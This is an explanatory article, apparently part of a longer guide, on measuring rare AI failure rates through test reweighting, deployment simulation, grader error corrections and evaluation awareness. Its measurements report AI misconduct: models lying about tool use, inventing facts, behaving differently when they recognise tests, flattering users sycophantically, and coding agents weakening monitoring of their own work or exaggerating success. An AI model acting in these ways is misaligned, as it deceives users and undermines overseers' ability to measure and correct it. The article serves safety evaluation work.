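In the example, each hard prompt has a weight of 0.002 and each ordinary prompt 1.998, which gives the same answer as using the strata. For real text, nobody knows these frequencies, but a tester can estimate their ratio by training a classifier on equal numbers of real and test queries. If the classifier gives a query a probability c of coming from real use, its weight is c/(1 − c).

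This fails for any kind of query missing from the test. Such queries add nothing to the sum, so the estimate is the same as if the AI never failed on them. The standard error doesn't reveal the problem, because it depends only on the queries in the test.

Very large weights cause a different problem. Suppose that one kind of query makes up 10% of real use but only one of the thousand test queries. That query gets a weight of 100, and its result alone moves the estimate by ten percentage points. A common measure of the information that remains is

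effective number of tests = (sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

which here is about 92 instead of 1,000. Testers sometimes cap the largest weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it towards the test's own mixture.

Both methods also assume that the model fails equally often on test queries and real queries of the same kind. Rewording a request can change its elicitation probability by orders of magnitude, so prompts written by professional testers may give the wrong failure rate for a topic even when the topic is weighted correctly.

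### Google's AI Overviews

In April 2026 The New York Times reported that AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above many Google search results, were giving tens of millions of wrong answers an hour. The article also appeared in The Star as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi, an AI company, had run 4,326 searches for the newspaper using questions from SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of factual questions. In February, 91% of the answers were correct, up from 85% the previous October. Google handles more than five trillion searches a year, and a 9% error rate on five trillion searches would give 450 billion wrong answers a year, or about 51 million an hour.

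With 4,326 questions, the sampling error on the 9% is less than one percentage point either way. The traffic figure is less certain because not every search produces an Overview (Ortiz, 2026, *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*). Citing the same analysis, Chandler (2026, *Google AI Overviews*) reports up to 225 billion wrong answers a year. That is half as many as there would be if every search produced an Overview, which implies that about half do.

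The choice of questions probably matters more than either. SimpleQA contains only questions that had led GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two older OpenAI models, to invent an answer, according to Ortiz, so they are more like the hard prompts in the example than a sample of what people search for. Google objected that the study "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google", that the benchmark contained errors, and that one AI had graded another. Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that the point about real searches was "somewhat valid".

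As a hypothetical example, if only a tenth of the searches with an Overview asked for facts of this kind, and the error rate on the rest was 1%, the overall error rate would be 1.8%. If half of all searches had an Overview, that rate would produce 45 billion wrong answers a year, a tenth of the newspaper's figure.

But Overviews may be wrong more than 9% of the time on some searches. SimpleQA leaves out questions whose answers change over time, which excludes much of the news. The Times article begins with a man who asked when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died and got an Overview that said there were no credible reports of his death. Reweighting the SimpleQA results can't show how common such errors are, because the benchmark has hardly any questions of this kind. Google could find out by grading the Overviews for a random sample of its own searches. It has published no comprehensive accuracy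 data of this kind, according to David Bader, a data scientist whom Ortiz interviewed.

### Deployment simulation

A developer who tests on real queries doesn't need weights. A new model has no real queries yet, but its predecessor does. OpenAI uses these in a method called deployment simulation, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe in five steps:

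1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count the known kinds with a fixed grader for each. The share of replies that a grader flags is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare.

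The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It included only the "Thinking" versions, which write out their reasoning before answering. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models. The rates therefore cover only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

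The graders covered 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The table shows some of the results for GPT-5.4 in incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Category | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
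| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

Across the releases, forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, 15 of the 20 forecasts were within a factor of two, and only the forecast for calculator hacking was off by more than a factor of five. In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but acts as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, which in a billion replies would mean 352,000 incidents instead of 17,000.

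### Predicting increases and decreases

Before a release, a developer may mainly want to know which failures will become more common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, tests made from real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Across nine categories of harmful content and three releases, the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 cases (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

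The gap depends partly on how one counts ties. In three of the 13 cases, all concerning extremism, Challenging Prompts found no failures with either model, and the paper counts that as a wrong prediction. Without those three, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Counting ties as errors is defensible, because a test that can't detect a rise in extremism puts a developer at a disadvantage. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

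### Assuming that nothing changes

The simplest forecast is that the new model will fail as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues tested the simulation against this assumption in a preregistered comparison, publishing the forecasts and the scoring rule before looking at the results. The simulation showed no advantage. It did better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66).

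The score measures how improbable each forecast made the observed number of failures:

score = −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p))/N

N is the number of replies, K is the number of failures among them, p is the forecast rate, and a lower score is better. Common failures affect the average most because K is much larger for them. The simulation lost about as much on fabricated facts as it gained on lying about tools. Without the simulation's loss on calculator hacking, the two methods would have scored almost the same.

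Other measures also show little difference between the simulation and the assumption of no change. Williams and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates on a logarithmic scale, over 60 combinations of category and release. But some failures are always far more common than others, so even a crude forecast will have a high correlation. In the published figures for GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for no change. The typical error (the geometric mean) is a factor of 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for no change.

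Williams and colleagues found that among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's rate did in 8. Among the other 9 categories, it did better in only 3. This finding is of limited use to developers because they learn which categories changed only after the release. The simulation is most valuable as a warning that a rate will change. For example, the rate of lying about tools tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted this almost exactly, while the previous model's rate could not have predicted any change.

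The preregistered analysis also changed over time, which is a reason for some caution. The first forecasts date from before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026. In April, after the release but before seeing the real rates, the researchers improved the simulation and registered new forecasts. After seeing the real rates, they found two mistakes. In one, they had entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. The simulation did not significantly beat that assumption in any of the three versions of the analysis (p = 0.64, 0.20 and 0.66).

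The simulation did better than rates estimated from Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories, with p = 0.047 in the final version. Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory because they made corrections after seeing the outcomes. For the forecasts made before the release, p was 0.13.

### Errors from the environment and from changed traffic

The simulation can go wrong because its environment differs from the real one or because people send the new model different messages. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by running another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 continued conversations from its own traffic:

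forecast/real rate = (forecast/simulation on new traffic) × (simulation on new traffic/real rate)

The first factor measures the effect of changed traffic, because only the conversations differ and the model and environment are the same. The second measures the effect of the environment, with the same model and the same source of conversations. If the environment halves the rate and the older conversations double it, the two effects cancel and the forecast will be right by luck.

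The environment caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from how ChatGPT generates its own, and they say they have since fixed this.

A developer could also cancel part of the environment's effect by simulating both the old and new models. For harassment, the simulated rates were 37.6 incidents per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4. Multiplying GPT-5.2's real rate of 56.0 by the ratio of the simulated rates (36.5/37.6) gives a forecast of 54.4 for GPT-5.4. This is much closer to the real rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. But across the nine categories for which the paper gives all the necessary figures, the adjustment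 lowers the typical error only from a factor of 1.48 to 1.39, so it needs testing on more releases.

### Changes within one deployment

Failure rates also change while the same model is in use. For the typical category, Williams and colleagues found more variation within one deployment than between successive models. Only the categories that changed most varied more between models. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, so not all of the variation within a deployment came from users.

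Some of it must also be chance. The GPT-5.1 sample has about 200,000 conversations over four weeks, or 50,000 a week. A failure that occurs in 10 out of 100,000 replies would appear about five times a week, and weekly counts from one to ten would be unremarkable.

The test of the GPT-5.4 forecasts covered only the second and third weeks after release, so good results there don't show that the forecasts will hold for months. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations instead of a long historical window. This should help with gradual changes in what people ask, but not with a new feature that changes how they use the model.

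### Simulating tools

Simulation is harder for agents, because what an agent does next depends on what its tools return. If a candidate model deletes a file during a simulation, the file must be gone at the next step. But letting an untested model work on real systems could cause the harm the developer wants to predict.

Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool responses in a trial based on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's staff used its coding agent, Codex. They gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these resources and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about the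 rate expected from guessing.

That result may somewhat overstate how realistic the simulator is. Williams and colleagues refined it over eight rounds against a GPT-5.4 judge, and a more capable model might still notice differences. But when GPT-5.4 repeated its own sessions in the simulator, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions, which is better evidence that the forecasts would be useful.

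### Failures too rare for the simulation

The audit of 700,000 real GPT-5.4 replies found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times, and there are at most ten new kinds, then none occurs at a rate above about 0.003%. At that rate, three billion messages a day would still produce 86,000 incidents.

A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has a 90% chance of not appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues propose addressing this with stratified sampling. Suppose that a failure happens only in conversations about dangerous chemicals, which make up one conversation in 1,000, and that the model fails in one out of 10,000 of these. A million random simulated conversations would contain about 0.1 failures, while a million about dangerous chemicals would contain about 100. Multiplying the rate measured in the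 chemical conversations by 0.001, their share of all conversations, then gives the overall rate of one in 10 million.

To collect that sample, the developer would have to search a billion conversations, which is less than a day of ChatGPT traffic. The developer would also have to guess correctly where the failures are. If half of them happened in kinds of conversations the developer left out, such as those about cooking, the estimate would be half the true rate.

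Old conversations also can't reveal failures that depend on new abilities. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for very long tasks that failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum had searched for toxic messages. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower failure rate in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

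This is better than one might expect from such old data. WildChat dates from April 2023 to May 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and that in 3% the user says only hello.

Across five models, 95% of Sheahan and Carroll's forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, the average error was 37 times as large as in the others. For both figures to be true, a few extremely large errors must account for most of that average. Even so, WildChat is a poor basis for forecasting how often an agent will fail.

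Outsiders also can't see the model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders read when they look for dishonesty. When Williams and colleagues withheld this reasoning from the graders, the average error in the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, although the difference wasn't statistically significant.

The rate also depends on whose sessions are sampled. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, applied the same graders to two sets of real sessions with coding agents. In SWE-chat, a public collection, the agent seriously weakened monitoring or review of its work without permission in 1.9% of about 5,000 sessions. In some 3,700 sessions by staff at Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works, the rate was 0.0%. For serious exaggeration of success, the rates were 1.8% and 0.1%. These differences are too large to be chance, but they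 may come from the models as well as the users, since the two groups used different mixtures of models. A company that used either rate to forecast failures among its own programmers' sessions could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

### Models that recognise tests

Test queries can also differ from real ones in ways that let a model recognise the test. Williams and colleagues showed complete conversations to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. For every type of traditional test, it correctly labelled 98.9% to 100% of the conversations as tests. It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, mostly because people were trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

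Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. In two groups of alignment tests, which check whether a model deceives people or cheats on tasks, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being tested in 1.2% of samples from one group and 26.8% from the other, compared with 0.018% in real traffic. In simulated deployments, every measure of awareness was within a factor of 2.6 of its value in real traffic. So the simulation removes most of the difference between tests and real traffic, at least for chat.

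Reweighting the test queries can't remove the difference between them and real queries. The method needs a classifier that sometimes assigns an intermediate probability that a query is real, and GPT-5.2 almost never did this for queries from traditional tests. Those queries would get weights close to zero, and nearly all real traffic would count as missing from the test.

### Does awareness change the failure rate?

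Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they notice they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that suppressing this awareness in a model increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding awareness reduced it.

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) found an effect in the opposite direction in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, which tested 37 models with downloadable weights. When harmful requests were presented as hypothetical, outright refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points, and in some cases the models complied up to 30 points more often. A test that looked hypothetical would make these models seem more dangerous than they are in real use. But most of the effects were small or uncertain. Only 21 of 140 comparisons were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about seven at the 5% level.

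*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), a pilot study, compared how models responded to the same tasks framed as a test, as real use, or neutrally. Only one of four model families, OLMo-3, refused more often when the task looked like a test. Before it was trained to follow instructions, OLMo-3 did the opposite, so that training seems to have reversed the effect.

The purpose a model attributes to a test may explain some of this disagreement. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* examined the written reasoning of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, on requests from a safety dataset. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it described a request in its reasoning as a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described one as a test of its limits.

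OpenAI found a similar pattern in agents that meet a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so these tests overstated the failure rate. Telling the agent that it was in a test did not significantly change its success rate. But telling it what the test measured changed the rate substantially, and a false description moved the rate in the opposite direction from a true one.

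No single factor can therefore correct for evaluation awareness. Even whether the correction should raise or lower the measured failure rate depends on the model and the test, and developers don't always publish enough to work that out. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of Anthropic's audit conversations, a judge linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, but Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether awareness made those choices better or worse. If every such choice had hidden a failure, the failure rate in the same situations without awareness could be 43 percentage points higher than the measured rate.

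In principle, a tester could treat recognition as another stratum, measure the failure rate separately for recognised and unrecognised tests, and reweight. But if the model recognises 99% of a thousand tests, only ten remain for estimating the failure rate on unrecognised ones. Even if none of those ten fails, the upper bound on that rate is 26%.

It may be more practical to measure how often an already deployed model shows a behaviour in real use and in tests, then multiply its successor's test rate by the ratio of the two. According to Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI has begun to track the gap between these rates. But the ratio may not hold for the successor, because the gap varied among the six models and was largest for those that most often misjudged what the test was measuring.

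## How do grading errors distort a low failure rate?

Even when the test queries match real ones and the model behaves the same on both, a grader has to decide which outputs are failures. If failures are rare, the grader's false alarms can easily outnumber the failures it finds.

### When most flags are wrong

A grader's sensitivity is the share of failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of good outputs it passes. The false alarm rate is 1 − specificity.

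Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 outputs, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99.9%, meaning it flags 90% of failures and 0.1% of good outputs. In 100,000 outputs, it will flag an average of 0.9 real failures and 100 good outputs, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A developer who mistook the flagged rate for the failure rate would forecast about a million failures in a billion queries instead of 10,000.

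For common failures the distortion runs the other way, because misses outnumber false alarms. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point where the two balance:

false alarm rate/(false alarm rate + miss rate) = 0.001/(0.001 + 0.1) = 1%

This grader therefore overstates failure rates below about 1% and understates those above it. It would do well on a test of hard prompts with a 20% failure rate, flagging 18.1% of outputs, but very badly on ordinary traffic.

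### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Epidemiologists have long had a correction for imperfect medical tests, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. If p is the true failure rate, the grader flags a share

flagged rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives

flagged rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

and solving for p gives

p = (flagged rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1)

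The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags good and bad outputs at the same rate. In the example, the flagged rate is 0.100899%, so p = 0.000899%/0.899, which is the true failure rate of one in 100,000.

This works only because the example gives the exact specificity. The table shows what the same flagged rate would imply under other specificities, with sensitivity still at 90%.

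| Assumed specificity | Implied failures per 100,000 outputs | Implied incidents in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 99.89% | below zero | none |
| 99.90% | 1 | 10,000 |
| 99.91% | 12 | 121,000 |
| 99.95% | 57 | 566,000 |
| 100% | 112 | 1.1 million |

Changing the grader's specificity by one hundredth of a percentage point multiplies the implied failure rate by twelve or makes it negative, depending on the direction of the change. Sensitivity matters much less. Halving it from 90% to 45% would only double the implied failure rate.

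Calibration samples are usually far too small to measure a low false alarm rate precisely. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a grader to decide whether pairs of review comments were similar. The grader recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly flagged 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, so its measured false alarm rate was 3.2%. The study therefore estimates the true rate of similar pairs as zero whenever the grader flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs. With only three errors, the true false alarm rate could be between about 0.7% and 9%.

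### How many outputs people have to check

To measure specificity, people have to check outputs and count how many good ones the grader flags. If they check 1,000 good outputs and find no false alarms, the rule of three still allows a false alarm rate of up to 0.3%, which is 300 times the failure rate in the example.

When failures are rare, the uncertainty in the corrected rate comes mostly from this step. With unlimited machine grading, the standard error is about

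√(f(1 − f)/g)/J

where f is the false alarm rate and g is the number of good outputs that people check. Measuring a false alarm rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 380,000 checks. Estimating the failure rate of one in 100,000 to within 50% takes 190 million.

Without the grader, people could reach the same precision with less work, by checking about 1.5 million random outputs and finding about 15 failures. Lee and colleagues give a condition for when a corrected grader yields a more precise estimate than human checking alone, given the same number of human checks. By their formula, the grader in the example would help only at failure rates above about 0.14%. They tested seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and none met the condition. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini met it.

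It is much better to use the grader to select outputs for people to check. People check a random sample of the flagged outputs and another of the unflagged ones, and the developer weights each group's failure rate by its share of all outputs, as with hard and ordinary prompts. In the example, 1.7 million graded outputs would contain about 1,700 flagged ones. Checking all of the flagged outputs would turn up about 15 real failures, enough to estimate the rate of caught failures to within 50%. This takes about a nine-hundredth of the work of checking 1.5 million outputs, and the developer doesn't need to know the grader's specificity.

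Missed failures are harder to measure because they make up only one in a million unflagged outputs. If people checked 10,000 unflagged outputs and found no failures, the upper bound on the rate of missed failures would be 0.03%, or 30 times the true failure rate. A sample of that size can reveal only a grader that misses many failures. A developer can instead divide the rate of caught failures by the share of known failures that the grader catches, provided that it catches unknown failures equally often.

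The people checking also make mistakes. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would add about 17 false failures to the 15 real ones and roughly double the estimate. Having a second person review each confirmed failure would take little time, since there would be only about 30.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) combines a large set of machine-graded outputs with a small random sample that people have graded too. It uses the small sample to estimate how far the grader is off on average, and subtracts that error:

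estimate = flagged rate in the large set − (flagged rate in the sample − failure rate in the sample)

Suppose a grader flags 3.0% of 100,000 replies. In a separate random sample of 1,000, people find 10 failures, and the grader flags 9 of these and 20 good replies. The grader's flag rate in the sample is therefore 2.9%, which is 1.9 percentage points above the failure rate of 1.0%. Subtracting this difference from 3.0% gives an estimated failure rate of 1.1% for the 100,000 replies.

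Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI is right on average for any sample size. But here it is less precise than using the human grades alone. Its standard error is 0.46 percentage points, compared with 0.31, because the grader's 20 false alarms add more noise than its 9 correct flags remove.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the grader a weight, λ:

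estimate = failure rate in the sample + λ × (flagged rate in the large set − flagged rate in the sample)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it ignores the grader. The best λ here is about 0.31, which gives an estimate of 1.03% with a standard error of 0.27 points. That is as precise as having people grade 37% more replies. If the failure rate were 30%, even ordinary PPI with a similar grader would be as precise as having people grade 4.6 times as many replies.

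Neither version helps much when failures are very rare. If one output in 100,000 is a failure and the grader's false alarm rate is 0.1%, a random sample of 1,000 outputs would probably contain no failures and zero, one or two false alarms. The PPI estimate would be about 100 times too high with no false alarms, roughly right with one, and negative with two. To get a better estimate, people would have to check a larger share of the flagged outputs than of the others and weight the results accordingly.

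Chen and colleagues prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Lee and colleagues still prefer Rogan–Gladen, because the human-graded sample often comes from somewhere other than the traffic of interest. Suppose people graded an old test in which 30% of outputs were failures, and an automated grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. The automated grader would flag 28.4% of that test, which is 1.6 points too low, so PPI would add 1.6 points to any flagged rate. On real traffic with a failure rate of 1%, the grader would flag 2.88%, and PPI would give 4.5%. Rogan–Gladen would give the correct 1%, as long as the grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate were the same on the test and on real traffic.

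*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) limits the grader's error rates to a plausible range before estimating the failure rate. This introduces a small bias but reduces random error, and it helped most when there were few human grades. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) addresses the case where developers only need to show that a failure rate is below a fixed limit.

### How accurate are safety graders?

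Graders' measured accuracy varies widely. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on protecting audio models from harmful requests, compared its grader's labels with human labels on 500 outputs. The grader missed 3 of 186 unsafe outputs (98.4% sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones (86.3% specificity), often because it reacted to the topic of an answer instead of its content. In this sample, 81% of the flags were right. At the same sensitivity and specificity, fewer than 1% of flags would be right if only one output in 1,000 were unsafe.

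A grader's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, can't be carried over from a test set to real traffic. OpenAI reported in the GPT-5 system card that, in conversations representative of real use, a grader reading the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of replies from o3, an earlier model, and 2.1% of replies from GPT-5. On a separate internal dataset, the grader had a precision of 81% and a sensitivity, the share of deceptive replies it caught, of 84%.

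The false alarm rate implied by these figures depends on how common deception was in that dataset. If half the conversations were deceptive, the rate would be about 20%, which is incompatible with a flagged rate of 2.1% unless the grader raises far fewer false alarms on real traffic. If 5% were deceptive, the false alarm rate would be about 1%. The corrected deception rates would then be 4.5% for o3 and 1.3% for GPT-5, a reduction by a factor of 3.5, compared with 2.3 in the raw figures.

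A grader's sensitivity depends on the kind of failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a grader that rates misbehaviour by coding agents on a scale from 0 to 4. Staff had labelled 21 real transcripts as level 3, and the grader rated these at least 3 in 97.6% of repeated trials. It did so in 69% of trials for 63 borderline cases. The researchers then simulated an unknown kind of misbehaviour by removing the relevant category from the grader's instructions. The grader still rated 95% of the level 3 cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half at least 3. Since reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, they could miss more than half of a new kind of serious misbehaviour.

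A grader can also spot a failure that never gets counted. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The automated check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but people found 23 defects in them. The language model doing the grading had often spotted such problems, and in a set of 220 conversations it noted a suspected bug in 125. But the check ignored these notes and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule.

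No correction can recover the failure rate from a check like this, which flagged nothing. The Rogan–Gladen formula then gives zero at most, and if sensitivity is zero and specificity is 100%, it is undefined because it divides zero by zero. Only people reading unflagged conversations could have found the defects.

### The same grader before and after release

In deployment simulation, Williams and colleagues ran the same fixed graders on simulated replies before release and on real ones afterwards. If the grader's error rates are the same both times, subtracting one flagged rate from the other cancels the false alarms:

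change in flagged rate = J × change in failure rate

Dividing one rate by the other cancels the sensitivity instead, but only if there are no false alarms. False alarms make the two rates look more alike than they are. Suppose a developer forecasts one failure in 100,000 outputs and the real rate is ten in 100,000. With the grader from the first example, the flagged rates would be 101 and 109 in 100,000, so the forecast would seem to be off by 8% when it was off by a factor of ten.

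Williams and colleagues' graders can't all have had so many false alarms. One flagged extremism in only about one in a million GPT-5 replies, and a grader's false alarm rate can't exceed the share of replies it flags. Even allowing for sampling error, this grader's false alarm rate was probably below one in 100,000. The limit is much looser for common categories such as fabricated facts.

If a grader always misses a certain kind of failure, both the forecast and the observed rate leave it out, so the two can match perfectly while users keep encountering that failure.

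Grading errors also don't cancel out in a comparison if they differ between the models. In OpenAI's tests with Challenging Prompts, the share of replies marked as hateful rose from 5.7% for GPT-5.4 to 13.2% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI attributed the score to requests to translate text with disallowed content, and its policies permit such translations. It also suspected that removing personal details from conversations caused some replies to be wrongly flagged for fabricated facts, and that this affected the two models differently.

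Differences in a grader's sensitivity can also hide a real change. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on a model's written reasoning revealing its intent. If a new model's reasoning were harder to read, the grader would catch less deception, and the deception rate would seem to fall.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how much a grader's accuracy can vary between the models it grades. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered exam questions, and a larger one, Gemma 4 31B, graded the answers. In mathematics, the grader's J was similar for both models, at 0.64 for Gemma 3 and 0.67 for Qwen. In biology, it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen. Using one calibration for both models there reversed the result of the comparison between them, and the confidence interval wrongly excluded a tie.

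Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing a calibration between models. When failures are rare, even a small difference between models matters. If the true failure rate fell from one in 100,000 to zero while the false alarm rate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, the flagged rate would still rise by about a fifth.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

The same problem affects estimates of how often users raise a sensitive subject, which a developer needs to choose the right query volume. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives such estimates for three kinds of distress.

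| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The 0.07% comes to about 560,000 people a week, according to City AM's *ChatGPT*. At three billion messages a day, 0.01% is 300,000 messages.

OpenAI warns that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in measurement can change the numbers significantly. It expects the estimates may change materially as its definitions, methods and users change. It also says detecting a useful share of these conversations means tolerating some false positives, and compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The categories overlap, so adding them would count some people twice.

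False alarms can inflate the share of users flagged more than the share of messages flagged. Suppose OpenAI counted anyone with at least one flagged message, and its grader wrongly flagged one message in 100,000. These errors would make up a tenth of the 0.01% of messages flagged for psychosis or mania. But someone who sent 26 messages in a week, the average in mid-2025, would have a 0.026% chance of a false flag that week, which is more than a third of the 0.07% of users flagged.

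These percentages describe what users write, not how ChatGPT answers, so none of them is a failure rate. For answers in real traffic, OpenAI published only the relative drop in replies that fell short of its standards, which was 65% to 80%. On a test of conversations about suicide and self-harm, the new model met those standards 91% of the time, but OpenAI had chosen these conversations because they were likely to go wrong.

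Human grading would also leave ChatGPT's failure rate uncertain. The clinicians who reviewed ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians who disagree on 23% of replies could report failure rates up to 23 percentage points apart.

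## Which incidents can a measured rate not predict?

Even a failure rate measured on real queries by an accurate grader covers only the failures the grader looked for, under the conditions of the test.

### A failure that no test covered

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first post about the problem, which Longterm Wiki reproduces.

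The tests before the release had mostly looked good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes hands-on trials by staff, safety tests focused mainly on malicious users, and automated tests of mathematics, programming and conversation. In an A/B test, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the release. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk.

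A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The test measured approval, for example through thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people often approve of flattery. The update had also added those ratings as a reward in the model's training. With more users, OpenAI would have measured approval more precisely and felt more confident in the wrong decision.

Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let behaviour problems block a release even when the metrics looked good, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before release. The new tests should catch sycophancy, but they won't catch failures nobody has thought to test for. Hands-on testing might, though the evidence here is one case in which the testers' suspicion was right. OpenAI did not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned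 out fine.

### How often will a new kind of failure appear?

Reviewers who read conversations without a fixed list of categories can use the Good–Turing method to estimate how often unseen kinds of failure will occur. Alan Turing developed the method during his wartime codebreaking, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953.

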